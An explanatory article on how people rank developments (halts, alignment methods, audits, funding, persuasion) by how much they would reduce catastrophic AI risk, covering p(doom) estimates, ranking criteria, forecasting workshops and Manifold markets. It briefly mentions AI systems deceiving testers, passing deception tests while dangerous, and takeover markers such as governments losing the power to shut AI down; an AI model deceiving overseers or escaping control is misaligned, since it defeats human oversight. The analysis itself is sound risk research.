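# Ranking developments by how likely each is to remove AI risk, and why such rankings are fragile

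## What is ranked, and what the ranking is for

Rankings of solutions to AI risk list possible developments, such as a new law, a scientific discovery or a very large donation, in order of how much each would lower the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Some come from surveys of dozens of experts, while others are a few lines posted on a forum.

On 30 September 2022, a user named Aorou posted a question on LessWrong, a forum where people argued about the dangers of AI long before chatbots became popular. Aorou asked readers to rank a list of developments by how likely each was to remove AI risk, whether by achieving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), by stopping AI development or in some other way.

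A candidate is any development that someone lists because it might remove or reduce the risk. Aorou's candidates included money, persuasion and agreement, with sums of up to $1 trillion. Aorou had gathered that the field was short of talented people rather than money, and so left out a gift of $10 million to an organisation, but included gifts of $1 billion and more because at that size the shortage of talent might stop mattering. Another candidate was giving money unconditionally to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Aorou used his name as a stand-in for any competent person who is extremely motivated to solve the problem, and listed this separately from funding an organisation because organisations have to look reasonable to their funders.

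The persuasion candidates involved convincing "major personalities", such as Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, by a given year. Widespread agreement by 2025 or 2030 required something like 97% of AI scientists to accept that the risk is real and that building an aligned AI is much harder than building an AI.

Readers had to assume that a candidate had been achieved, then judge whether it would be more likely to nullify the risk than another on the list. Aorou put off the question of how hard each candidate would be to achieve. This is reasonable, because people who think about difficulty too early tend to reject strong ideas before asking what those ideas would do. But it also favours candidates that assume most of the success they are supposed to bring about. "Every laboratory adopts a working alignment method" would rank near the top of any such list without helping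 anyone decide what to do next.

In the one recorded answer, the author ranked widespread agreement about the risk by 2025 first and dismissed nearly everything else. The author reasoned that about 90% of the field's problems are problems of time pressure, which exists because people do not agree about the risk. On this reasoning, persuading prominent people is only a step towards agreement unless they include everyone who sets priorities at every competitive company and government in the West and China. Recruiting more talented young people would help a little but would not reduce the time pressure. The author did not dismiss a trillion dollars, because it could pay for things like buying the chipmaker Nvidia at 2022 prices.

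This is quite a good argument about bottlenecks, but the author assumed without proof that society would invest accordingly if people genuinely believed in the risk. Aorou had also described agreement among scientists, whereas the answer ended by preferring "political consensus", which is a much bigger thing. The 97% figure resembles a famous one about climate scientists, whose agreement has not ended carbon emissions.

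### Probabilities before and after

Aorou used "AI risk" to mean mainly the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The slang for this is p(doom), which OODA Loop's *Behind the curtain what if they're right* defines as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. The event can happen at most once, so nobody can find this probability by counting cases, and the number is a degree of belief. Someone who says 20% is as confident of the catastrophe as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

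The number depends heavily on what counts as the catastrophe, called U here. Six days before the ranking question, Aorou put the chance of doom from AI within 50 years at around 80%. About a week after that estimate, Aorou cut it to between 20% and 40%, despite being no more hopeful about the technology. The first figure had included both extinction and other terrible futures, such as one in which a few people own all the AI and everyone else lives miserably with no hope of overthrowing them.

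A conditional probability is the degree of belief that someone would hold on learning that something else is true. The notation is P(U|c), "the probability of U given c". Aorou's first estimate came with one of these: 80% overall, but 95% if AI keeps getting better. A rule ties such figures together:

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × (1 − P(c))

Suppose that AI would pose almost no danger if it stopped improving. Then 0.80 = 0.95 × P(AI keeps improving), so the probability that AI keeps improving is about 0.84. On that assumption, Aorou was giving AI roughly a one in six chance of stalling, perhaps without noticing.

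The baseline risk, P(U), is the probability of the catastrophe before anyone assumes anything about the candidates. The residual risk is the probability that remains if a candidate comes about. A candidate that lowers someone's estimate from 80% to 30% reduces the risk enormously but still leaves a frightening amount of it. Whether it should rank above a candidate with a smaller but surer effect depends on which of several competing criteria one uses.

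A development that leaves little risk from AI is not necessarily a solution. Aorou argued that AI might stop improving because some other disaster could strike humanity first. Learning that such a disaster had happened would bring the probability of doom from AI close to zero, but nobody would want to cause one.

### How far apart people start

Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to OODA Loop. Yann LeCun, one of the prominent people Aorou wanted someone to convince, has called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. At the AI company Anthropic, co-founder Benjamin Mann has given a range of 0–10%, and computer scientist Paul Crowley a figure above 80%. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has said 35–40%. Others give no number. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research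 Institute, calls the likelihood of extinction on the default path "unacceptably high", which is hard to average with numerical estimates.

Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. People have different time limits in mind, only some assume that human-level AI will arrive, and some count more outcomes as "doom" than others do. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between Mann and Crowley.

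The baseline may also already include some of the developments being ranked. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. His optimism already counts on that response, so supposing that it happens should change his estimate less than it would change the estimate of someone who had not expected it.

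The starting level of risk can reverse a ranking. Suppose an alignment method would halve the risk, and a halt to AI development would leave a risk of 4% because some laboratory evades it. The halt leaves less risk than the method only if the starting risk is above 8%.

| Baseline risk | After the method | After the halt | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 4% | The halt |
| 6% | 3% | 4% | The method |

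These two people agree completely about what each candidate would do. They still give opposite answers to Aorou's question.

### Solutions, dangers and warning signs

Many of the published rankings in this area are of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give ratings over several rounds and learn something about the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms in the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They thought 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm if business went on as usual.

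The worst dangers on that list do not necessarily have the most effective remedies. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to cut corners to stay ahead, could be among the worst dangers and also among the hardest to reduce, while an easy measure against a middling danger might work almost perfectly. One remedy may also act on several dangers. The experts' figures also assume "business as usual", so somebody who shares Pichai's expectation of a response could accept them all and still hold a lower baseline.

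*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is closer to what Aorou wanted. In it, 76 experts rated how effective they thought 27 measures would be. They could separately mark a measure as technically infeasible, which kept difficulty partly out of the rating. Specialists judged the measures against four systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another, so an overall ranking would require deciding how much each risk counts. The make-up of the panel also matters. About 41% of the experts came from academia, 40% from non-profit organisations and 8%, or about six people, from industry.

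*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a blunter comparison of four courses the world could take, including a light-touch world much like the present one and a world in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to hold back each other's AI projects. It calls the risk unacceptable in every course except building an "off switch" and then halting dangerous development. This is closer to a pass/fail test than a ranking, and it doesn't order the three courses that fail.

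A warning sign, or indicator, changes someone's estimate of the risk whether or not it changes the risk itself. If testers catch an AI system deceiving them, a forecaster may raise the estimate, even though the system was just as dangerous before the test. It makes sense to rank warning signs by how much a person would learn from them. Some events belong on both kinds of list. For example, if 97% of AI scientists came to agree about the danger, their agreement might bring funding and laws, but it might also be a sign that the evidence had become very alarming.

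### Who wants an order, and for what

Funders need to know what their next dollar would do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned a survey of the field for this purpose. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* covered 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. He concluded that communication and the kind of policy advocacy that gets proposals implemented are neglected, since both technical and policy research reduce risk only if governments take them up. A funder could not have learned this from Aorou's list, because it sets a $10 billion gift beside a worldwide agreement with no price attached, and so compares a cost with an outcome.

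A funder may also care more about the baseline risk than about how remedies are ranked. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered $1.5 million to anyone who could move its probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that human-level AI arrives, below 3% or above 75%. Presumably it would have spent its money differently at either of those probabilities. An individual donor's giving can change even when the estimate doesn't. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, one donor put advocacy for pausing or slowing AI ahead of alignment research, and admitted to having avoided the whole subject for years out of emotional distaste. The donor's p(doom) had not really gone up over that time, but the threat had come to feel more real.

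Somebody choosing what to work on has a narrower problem. Aorou was in this position, and in the earlier post professed to be a terrible programmer with no knowledge of machine learning and wondered about helping through persuasion and politics instead. Such a person soon has to consider difficulty, because what matters is how much one more person with those skills would add. Todd wrote the list in *What would actually reduce AI risk* with this sort of decision in mind. He looks for interventions that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different outlooks, and then for those that are most neglected relative to what they could achieve, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He doubts that any single solution guarantees survival. A reader who shares that doubt will want a portfolio of interventions, and the top item in a ranking of single developments may be a poor guide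 to the best portfolio.

Campaigners need to decide what order to pursue developments in. In *For Strategic Partners*, the campaign group ControlAI asks officials and other authority figures to acknowledge the risk of extinction publicly, and presents this and its other policies as incremental steps towards a world safe from superintelligence. A minister's speech removes almost no risk by itself and would do badly under Aorou's test, but it could still be the right thing to work for first if later steps cannot happen without it.

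Forecasters want events with dates and clear conditions, so that somebody can eventually say whether they happened, even when the wait is as long as in the prediction market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?*

All of these rankings involve the same choices: how to set a criterion, list the candidates, separate what each would cause from what it would only reveal, collect probabilities, combine the judges' answers, test whether the order is stable, and then revise and use the ranking. Aorou made the early choices quickly in a short post. The criterion was the word "nullify", and the list, whose first deadline was 2025, was whatever one worried person could think of. The phrase "If we made that happen" established that the question was about causing things. Aorou asked for no numbers and said that a ranking with no explanation was better than no ranking.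 There was one judge, and nobody tested the order under a different wording.

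## Choosing what counts as removing the risk

Aorou's word "nullify" could mean several things. One reader might rank first the development that would leave the least danger, while another might prefer the one most likely to end the danger altogether. A forecaster might also consider how likely each development is to happen, and a funder would want to know what each one costs. The same person could therefore produce four different rankings without changing any beliefs.

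Someone who puts the baseline risk at 20% might compare three hypothetical developments. The first is a verified global halt, in which every country stops building more capable AI and inspectors can confirm that they have. The second is an alignment method that works, at least on the AI systems that exist at the time. The third is mandatory audits, which require AI companies to let outsiders inspect their systems.

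| Candidate | Chance of coming about | Residual risk | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified global halt | 2% | 4% | 25% |
| Alignment method | 15% | 8% | 45% |
| Mandatory audits | 50% | 17% | 1% |

The last column gives the probability that the candidate, if it happens, brings the risk below 1%. The arithmetic assumes that making a candidate happen would change the risk by the same amount as learning that it had happened, which is often false.

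### Four criteria, four orders

The simplest criterion is the lowest residual risk:

score = P(U|c), lowest first

The halt ranks first with 4%, followed by the method with 8% and the audits with 17%. This ranking suits people who want to know what a safe world would look like before they worry about getting there, but it is a poor guide to where to work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five plans, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. But Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. Plan D assumes only a small team with limited computing power inside an AI company.

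The chance of removal uses a threshold, t:

score = P(R < t | c), highest first

R is the risk that would remain once people had seen how the candidate worked out, and P(U|c) is the average of R. If a complete success leaves a risk of 0.5%, the halt leaves 0.5% a quarter of the time and about 5.2% otherwise, perhaps because some laboratory evades it. The method leaves 0.5% in 45% of cases and about 14% in the rest, perhaps because it fails on more capable systems. Ranked by the chance of complete success, the method comes first, ahead of the halt and the audits, even though it leaves twice as much risk as the halt on average. This criterion suits someone who would find a 5% chance of catastrophe almost as intolerable as a 14% chance.

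Expected contribution brings in the chance that the candidate happens at all:

score = P(c) × (P(U) − P(U|c)), highest first

The method scores 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 percentage points, the audits 0.50 × 3 = 1.5, and the halt only 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. This suits forecasters who want to know where good news is likely to come from. (A forecaster deciding what to watch would use value of information, which counts how much one expects to learn from either answer.)

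The baseline in this formula already includes the chance of each candidate. Someone who gives the audits even odds and puts the overall risk at 20% must be averaging 17% with audits and 23% without them. If a government ruled out audits, the estimate would rise by 3 points. Ruling out the method would raise it by only 2.1 points, and ruling out the halt by 0.3. So the method ranks first by how much good news to expect, but the audits rank first by how much the present estimate depends on each candidate.

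Funders need a fourth criterion, the expected reduction per unit of money or effort:

score = increase in P(c) × (P(U|not c) − P(U|c)) ÷ cost, highest first

The formula compares c with not c because spending money on a candidate makes c slightly more likely and not c less likely by the same amount. Suppose that $100 million would raise the chance of the halt from 2% to 2.5%, of the method from 15% to 16%, or of the audits from 50% to 54%. Spending it on the audits would then lower the risk by 0.24 percentage points, on the method by 0.14, and on the halt by 0.08.

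| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest residual risk | Halt | Method | Audits |
| Chance of removal | Method | Halt | Audits |
| Expected contribution | Method | Audits | Halt |
| Reduction per $100 million | Audits | Method | Halt |

The last row is the least certain. If the same money raised the chance of the halt by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the halt would rank first. Probably nobody can estimate the effect of a treaty campaign that precisely.

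The same thing happens with real forecasts. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause on AI development, held a workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. One worry was that AI agents might improve themselves by rewriting the software around the language model they run on. The participants gave a 7% chance that there would be restrictions on models calling their own programming interfaces, and thought these would lower the probability of self-improvement from 90% to 67%. They gave a 5% chance to the same restrictions combined with a ban on releasing powerful models openly, which they thought would lower it to 60%.

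The combined policy leaves less risk, but the restrictions alone have a slightly higher expected contribution, at 1.50 points against 1.43. That gap is too small to base anything on, since only five or six people answered each question on average. They were also forecasting self-improvement, which is only a step towards catastrophe, and their median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 2%.

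### How little risk is little enough

The 1% threshold in the example is arbitrary, and the order depends on it. At a threshold of 6%, the halt always succeeds, because both 0.5% and 5.2% are below it. The method still succeeds only 45% of the time. The halt therefore replaces the method in first place, even though the estimates for both are unchanged.

Published thresholds differ by much more than this. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests calling the alignment problem solved when the risk from creating superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) falls to about 1 in 1,000. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives the example of a legal limit of 1% existential risk per company per month.

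A monthly limit of 1% is far from removing the risk, because three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. To keep their total at 1%, each would have to stay below roughly 0.02% a month. The AI Futures Project admits that its limit is enormously high, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* notes that industrial safety limits apply per event or per year, whereas p(doom) usually covers a whole period. One has to convert between these units before comparing the figures.

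A strict threshold also ignores reductions in risk that fall short of it. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that outside assessors estimate a 75% risk of irreversible takeover if the United States develops AI at full speed, and about 40% if regulators cap each company's risk. Cutting the risk by about 35 points would be a major achievement, but anyone ranking developments only by whether they get the risk below 1% would give it no credit.

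### Which catastrophe

"Doom", as in Aorou's first estimate, may combine several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three. Extinction means no humans are left alive. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

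These outcomes overlap, so nobody can get the total risk by adding their probabilities. Nor can one simply multiply the chances of avoiding each, because they are not independent. The total also divides according to whether a civilisation-scale disaster, D, happens:

P(E) = P(E and D) + P(E and not D)

E stands for any of the three permanent outcomes. The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. Even an effective plan for surviving disasters would not reduce that term. A disaster that killed billions would not count as E if the survivors could rebuild and still governed themselves.

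The ranking of the hypothetical candidates can change with the definition of the risk. Suppose the 20% baseline covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the same person also has estimates for a narrower and a broader definition of catastrophe.

| What counts as the catastrophe | Baseline | After the halt | After the method | After audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
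| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 20% | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| Loss of most future value | 30% | 25% | 15% | 27% |

The method ranks first against extinction, because AI systems that do what people intend are unlikely to kill everyone. It ranks below the halt once disempowerment counts, because people might still come to depend on obedient systems so completely that they could no longer run anything themselves. It returns to first place in the bottom row, because a permanent halt would give up whatever good advanced AI could do, and anyone who expects a great deal of good from it will count this as a huge loss.

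The bottom row is worth keeping for anyone who doubts that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence will want to solve the other problems and will leave everyone else able to insist on it. The argument for dropping the row depends on both being true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptic who argues that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other problem will matter, while people can use an aligned one to solve the other problems.

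It also matters whose future counts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the standpoint of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On this view a long halt is itself deadly, because people alive today would grow old and die while waiting. Bostrom says in an introductory note that he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but set that aside. So the paper is not evidence that a halt does badly on the criteria above, which count only the risk of catastrophe.

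A ranking also needs to specify whose actions the risk comes from. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country that restrains its own companies while a rival races. In the model, a monthly cap on risk lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global probability of one, because it slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A regulator who measured only domestic risk would rate this policy as an improvement.

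People who agree on which outcome to prevent can still disagree about when it has happened. The AI Futures Project contrasts early markers of a takeover, such as the US government losing the ability to shut down AI companies, with late ones, such as a billion deaths. An emergency shutdown might rank highly if the late marker is used but be useless in practice, because governments could lose the power to order it well before anyone dies.

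### Delay is not removal

A temporary halt may only postpone the catastrophe. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk whenever anybody builds it, and that a halt moves its arrival from 2035 to 2060. The residual risk after the halt is zero if we count only catastrophes before 2050, but 20%, the same as without a halt, if we count catastrophes up to 2100.

Delay helps if people use the time well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a 50% risk for a superintelligence built in 2022 and guesses that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Waiting also exposes people to "state risks" such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them, but the paper estimates that these add only about 0.003 percentage points a year. On those numbers, a year of delay is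 clearly worthwhile.

The comparison with other new technologies is harder. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, the same work puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent those catastrophes, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 points a year, well below the estimated gain of one point from a year of research. But the risk may not be spread evenly, because a new invention could create a danger suddenly. The estimated gain is also very uncertain, and if it were really 0.1 points a year, the case for delay would almost disappear.

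A pause, too, removes only some of the danger from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger from training. The danger from use continues every month, though safety research can reduce it.

In one version of the model, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Because it has more chips by then, it can keep to the original pace with a smaller share of them and devote more computing power to safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work as promised, a variant that puts all the spare computing power into safety leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The reduction comes from what the laboratory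 does during the delay, and it depends on a rate of progress in safety research that, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

An international pause may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. In Gan's other model, two countries stop advancing their AI but keep accumulating chips. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated. After two years it would need less than six, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond. Closer monitoring could deter cheating, but it would eventually cost more than the agreement is worth. With the model's illustrative numbers, this happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

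The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a far longer delay, in which the US and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a plan that includes a five-year pause. The group thinks international agreements could delay superintelligence by years or even decades, whereas the United States acting alone could delay it by at most about a year. It also warns that if an agreement collapsed, the computing power left unused while it was in force could cause a very fast takeoff. Anyone giving a residual risk for "a halt" therefore needs to say how long the halt lasts and what happens when it ends.

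### Side effects

Two candidates that remove the same amount of risk can do very different things to the rest of the world. In 2023 Christopher King proposed a five-level scale for this, based openly on how much he disliked the side effects:

| Level | What the solution does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Counteracts a dangerous AI's actions directly and affects nothing else |
| 2 | Shuts down only the projects on the verge of creating a dangerous superintelligence |
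| 3 | Attacks the economy in some narrow way, for example by burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on |
| 4 | Gives a group of people power to attack or outlaw AI research, or lobbies a group that already has it |
| 5 | Causes an existential catastrophe in order to prevent an even worse future of immense suffering |

The scale is useful because it shows that ranking developments only by residual risk from AI gives no reason to object to level 5, a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive for AI to harm. Listing side effects in a separate column makes the objection visible.

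But the levels are crude. King's typical example of level 4 is using AI to become dictator of the world, yet mandatory audits would also belong there, because a legislature would be outlawing unaudited AI research. Destroying every AI chip on Earth gets a milder rating than an ordinary safety law. The levels classify interference by kind and are a poor guide to how much harm it does, how long it lasts or whether the people affected agreed to it.

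Using the scale as a filter and rejecting everything above level 3 would rule out both the halt and the audits and leave only the method, whatever the probabilities. That result would be hard to defend to anyone who accepts ordinary regulation. It is better to record side effects beside the risk figures, in whatever units suit them, as Gan does with the loss to customers. The plan that leaves an 8% risk also gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the model never converts one figure into the other. Readers can then decide whether the trade is worthwhile, which doesn't seem difficult in this case.

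### Whether to count difficulty

Aorou set difficulty aside, and there is a decent case for doing so. How a halt would affect the risk is partly a technical question, while whether governments will agree to one is a political question, and few people are good at answering both. The political answer can also change much faster. Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave a 10% chance that the US would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first, even though such a disaster would not necessarily change how well the limits worked.

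Low probabilities can also discourage the effort that would raise them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan in *AI 2040* "a wish list". Such a list can be useful even if the phrase is a criticism, because people have to describe an agreement before anyone can negotiate it.

Candidates with success built into their wording, such as "every laboratory adopts a working alignment method", come out on top. A small change from "a verified global halt" to "a verified global halt that nobody evades" creates another. In the example, the new wording covers only the quarter of cases in which the halt fully succeeds. The candidate's residual risk falls from 4% to 0.5% and it easily tops the list, although nobody has found a new way to reduce the risk.

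Narrowing a candidate in this way can't raise its expected contribution, because it only divides the credit. The halt that nobody evades has a 0.5% chance of happening, so it contributes 0.005 × 19.5, or about 0.10 points. The halt that somebody evades contributes the other 0.22 of the original 0.32. Expected contribution rewards vagueness instead. "Governments do something useful about AI" would get credit for halts, audits and much else, so it might rank first despite being too vague to act on.

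It is best to estimate the effect and the chance separately before combining them, because the two columns then show why a candidate ranks where it does. The halt ranks first by residual risk, and only its 2% chance puts it last by expected contribution. With the baseline held at 20%, that chance would have to exceed about 9% for the halt to overtake the audits and about 11% to overtake the method. People who think diplomacy could raise the chance that far have a good reason to work on it, but those who think it could reach 3% at most should probably work on something else.

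## Writing the list of candidates

Some of Aorou's candidates could lead to others. A trillion dollars might pay for persuading famous people, which might in turn produce the worldwide agreement. If all three happened and the danger passed, somebody would have to decide which of them deserved the credit. Two people who expected the same future could decide differently and so produce different rankings.

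### What a usable list needs

When entries overlap, adding up their probabilities counts some futures more than once. If a list includes both "a binding treaty on AI" and "a verified global halt", many futures fall under both entries, because most halts would involve a treaty. Whoever writes the list can narrow one entry to remove the overlap ("a binding treaty that stops short of a halt"), or let the entries overlap and never add their probabilities.

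A list also needs a catch-all entry, such as "something else", because nobody can think of every way the danger might end. Without one, judges have to spread the probability of the futures nobody imagined over the listed entries.

The entries should be similarly broad. "Governments regulate AI" is always at least as likely as "governments license large training runs", because licensing is one way of regulating. The entries can't all be exactly equally broad, but it is easy enough to avoid comparing a whole field of policy with one clause of a bill.

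Each entry needs a deadline, because almost any development becomes more likely when given more time. It also needs wording that lets a later observer tell whether the development happened, and such wording is harder to write than it seems.

| Vague entry | Entry that an observer could check |
|---|---|
| A verified global halt | By the end of 2032, the United States and China have ratified a ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power, and each has let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres |
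| A working alignment method | By the end of 2032, two outside institutes have found no deception in the most capable AI system on sale, using tests they published in advance |
| Mandatory audits | By the end of 2032, US law forbids companies to release their most capable AI systems without an outside audit |

The checkable version of the alignment entry leaves more risk than the vague version seemed to, because an AI system could pass every published test for deception and still be dangerous. The checkable version is still better, because the vague one included success in its wording.

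A small betting market shows how much can depend on the wording. On the website Manifold, people bet play money on the answers to questions. A share in an answer pays out if that answer proves right, so people read its price as a probability. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has four answers: an AI winter, meaning a slump in AI progress (42%), benign superintelligence (30%), an effective international moratorium (15%) and other (13%). The list is good in that it is short, has a catch-all and gives a paragraph of criteria for each answer.

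But the market's creator later clarified that "AI winter" will win if humanity is alive and there is no significant political restraint on AI, even if superintelligence still seems possible. So 2035 would count as a winter if companies were advancing quickly but had not quite reached superintelligence. "Benign superintelligence" will win if a superintelligence exists and the species survives, even if the AI is malign and has killed many people. Someone who read only the labels would badly misunderstand both prices. The deadline is also loose, because the question asks traders to imagine 1 January 2035 but the creator will settle it on 30 December of that year.

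### Yudkowsky's fifteen stories

The best-known list of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Traders bet on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) will have turned out okay, if it does. Yudkowsky supplied fifteen possible explanations, labelled A to O, and the list also has a catch-all for "something wonderful" that none of them describes.

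An "okay" outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible future, and people now alive must not suffer death or any other awful fate. The best possible future is one in which AI correctly carries out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. That future includes the use of distant galaxies, so a world where everyone lives happily on Earth while an AI keeps the rest of the universe would not count as okay.

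In a LessWrong discussion of the market, *Arguably the most important topic*, one reader asked why 20% was okay when 0.00002% would feel great. A reply called the threshold "arbitrary and personal". Another reader thought it disingenuous to argue that AI will probably end badly for humans while counting "hundreds of galaxies of humans" as a bad ending. The 20% threshold makes the market hard to compare with forecasts of extinction alone.

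The prices of nine answers on four dates were as follows.

| Reason for an okay outcome | 8 June 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 15 Dec 2025 | 23 Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple method just works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being nice | 23% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| AI advances slowly enough for safe experiments | 5% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| Something not on the list | 8% | 9% | 8% | 16% |
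| Ordinary alignment work is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 8% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| AI does the alignment research for us | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes today's | 12% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| A tremendous effort delays AI until researchers solve alignment | 7% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Worldwide coordination holds off AGI until people can enhance themselves | 5% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3% |
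| An AI that nobody can align happens to want a good universe | 1% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |

The simple method led in June and November, but on 15 December the last row led on Manifold with 33%. It had stood at 1.5% three weeks earlier, and by late February it was down to 1.3%. A few traders probably pushed the price up and others later pushed it back, since it is hard to imagine a discovery about AI that would justify both moves. One trader reported once raising the same answer from 1% to 8% by buying it, on the theory that many superintelligences might come to value happy experiences.

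A small bet can move an answer far up the ranking. A trader on Manifold noticed that 3 mana would move one answer from 0% to 10%, which would have put it in fourth place. The answer about a new kind of AI once reached 80%, apparently because a trader called Krantz had strong beliefs about it. Krantz told other traders that the main purpose of these bets was to convey information to people with influence over research.

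Differences of a point or two at the bottom of this list are meaningless. One answer is a joke about people who think outcomes become more likely when someone divides them into many categories, and its probability gives a rough measure of the noise. On 14 September 2025 it stood at 3% on Manifold, while worldwide coordination to prevent AGI stood at 1.7%.

### What the prices estimate

Even perfect prices would not answer Aorou's question. Aorou asked how likely an okay outcome is if a development happens, P(okay | development). Yudkowsky's traders estimate how likely each story is to be the reason if the outcome is okay, P(reason | okay). Bayes' rule connects the two:

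P(reason | okay) = P(okay | reason) × P(reason) ÷ P(okay)

A development's chance of leading to an okay outcome can differ widely from its share of the total probability of an okay outcome. Imagine a world with two possibilities. There is a 98% chance that companies carry on training AI on human data and rewarding good behaviour, which turns out okay one time in ten. There is a 2% chance that the world halts AI until people have enhanced their own intelligence, which turns out okay eight times in ten. The probability of an okay outcome is then 9.8% + 1.6% = 11.4%. Carrying on accounts for 86% of that and the halt for 14%. A well-informed trader would price them at those percentages, although the halt is eight times as likely to end well.

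The prices also don't measure how likely things are to turn out okay. Two people could agree on every price in the table even if one puts that chance at 1% and the other at 99%.

The obvious complaint about betting on the end of the world is that nobody can collect. A LessWrong user called scrooge mcduck argues that prices in markets such as "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" behave like opinion polls, because people who bet on doom cannot win anything unless they are dead. People who bet against it have to wait so long that they would do better elsewhere. Yudkowsky's market mostly escapes the first problem. Every answer pays only if the outcome is okay, so the prospect of death doesn't favour one answer over another. (There is one exception. The story in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it counts as okay even if many people now alive die, so the winners might not be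 around.)

The wait is a bigger problem, because traders may have to leave their mana, which is play money, in the market for decades. They may not care much about it if they receive a share in a fifth of the attainable value of the universe. One trader called the market a "keynesian beauty contest", in which people bet on what other people will bet on. Traders in a side market on Manifold give a 29% chance that the original market will cancel the bets without ever reaching a verdict.

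The creator of the 2060 market about avoiding doom tried to avoid this problem. That market closed after a short trading period and returned everyone's mana, and the creator promised to restore the bets in 2060 for experts to grade, if there are any then. Until then, the main incentive is the hope of looking wise. One trader complained on Manifold that the design gave no consequences for bad answers. That is true, but Yudkowsky's version penalizes traders mainly for misjudging each other.

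### The same question with other lists

The order may depend on the betting rules. A version on Manifold used Yudkowsky's answers but made it easier to bet against them. There, the new kind of AI led at 20%, and the simple method, which led the original for most of the period, had only 4%. But that version had just 13 traders, so it is weak evidence that the rule changed the order.

In another version, traders could submit their own answers. It was much busier, with 349 traders, and the leading answers were "We create a truth economy" (15%) and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" (14%). An open list brings in ideas one author would miss, but also advertisements and jokes, so somebody has to edit it.

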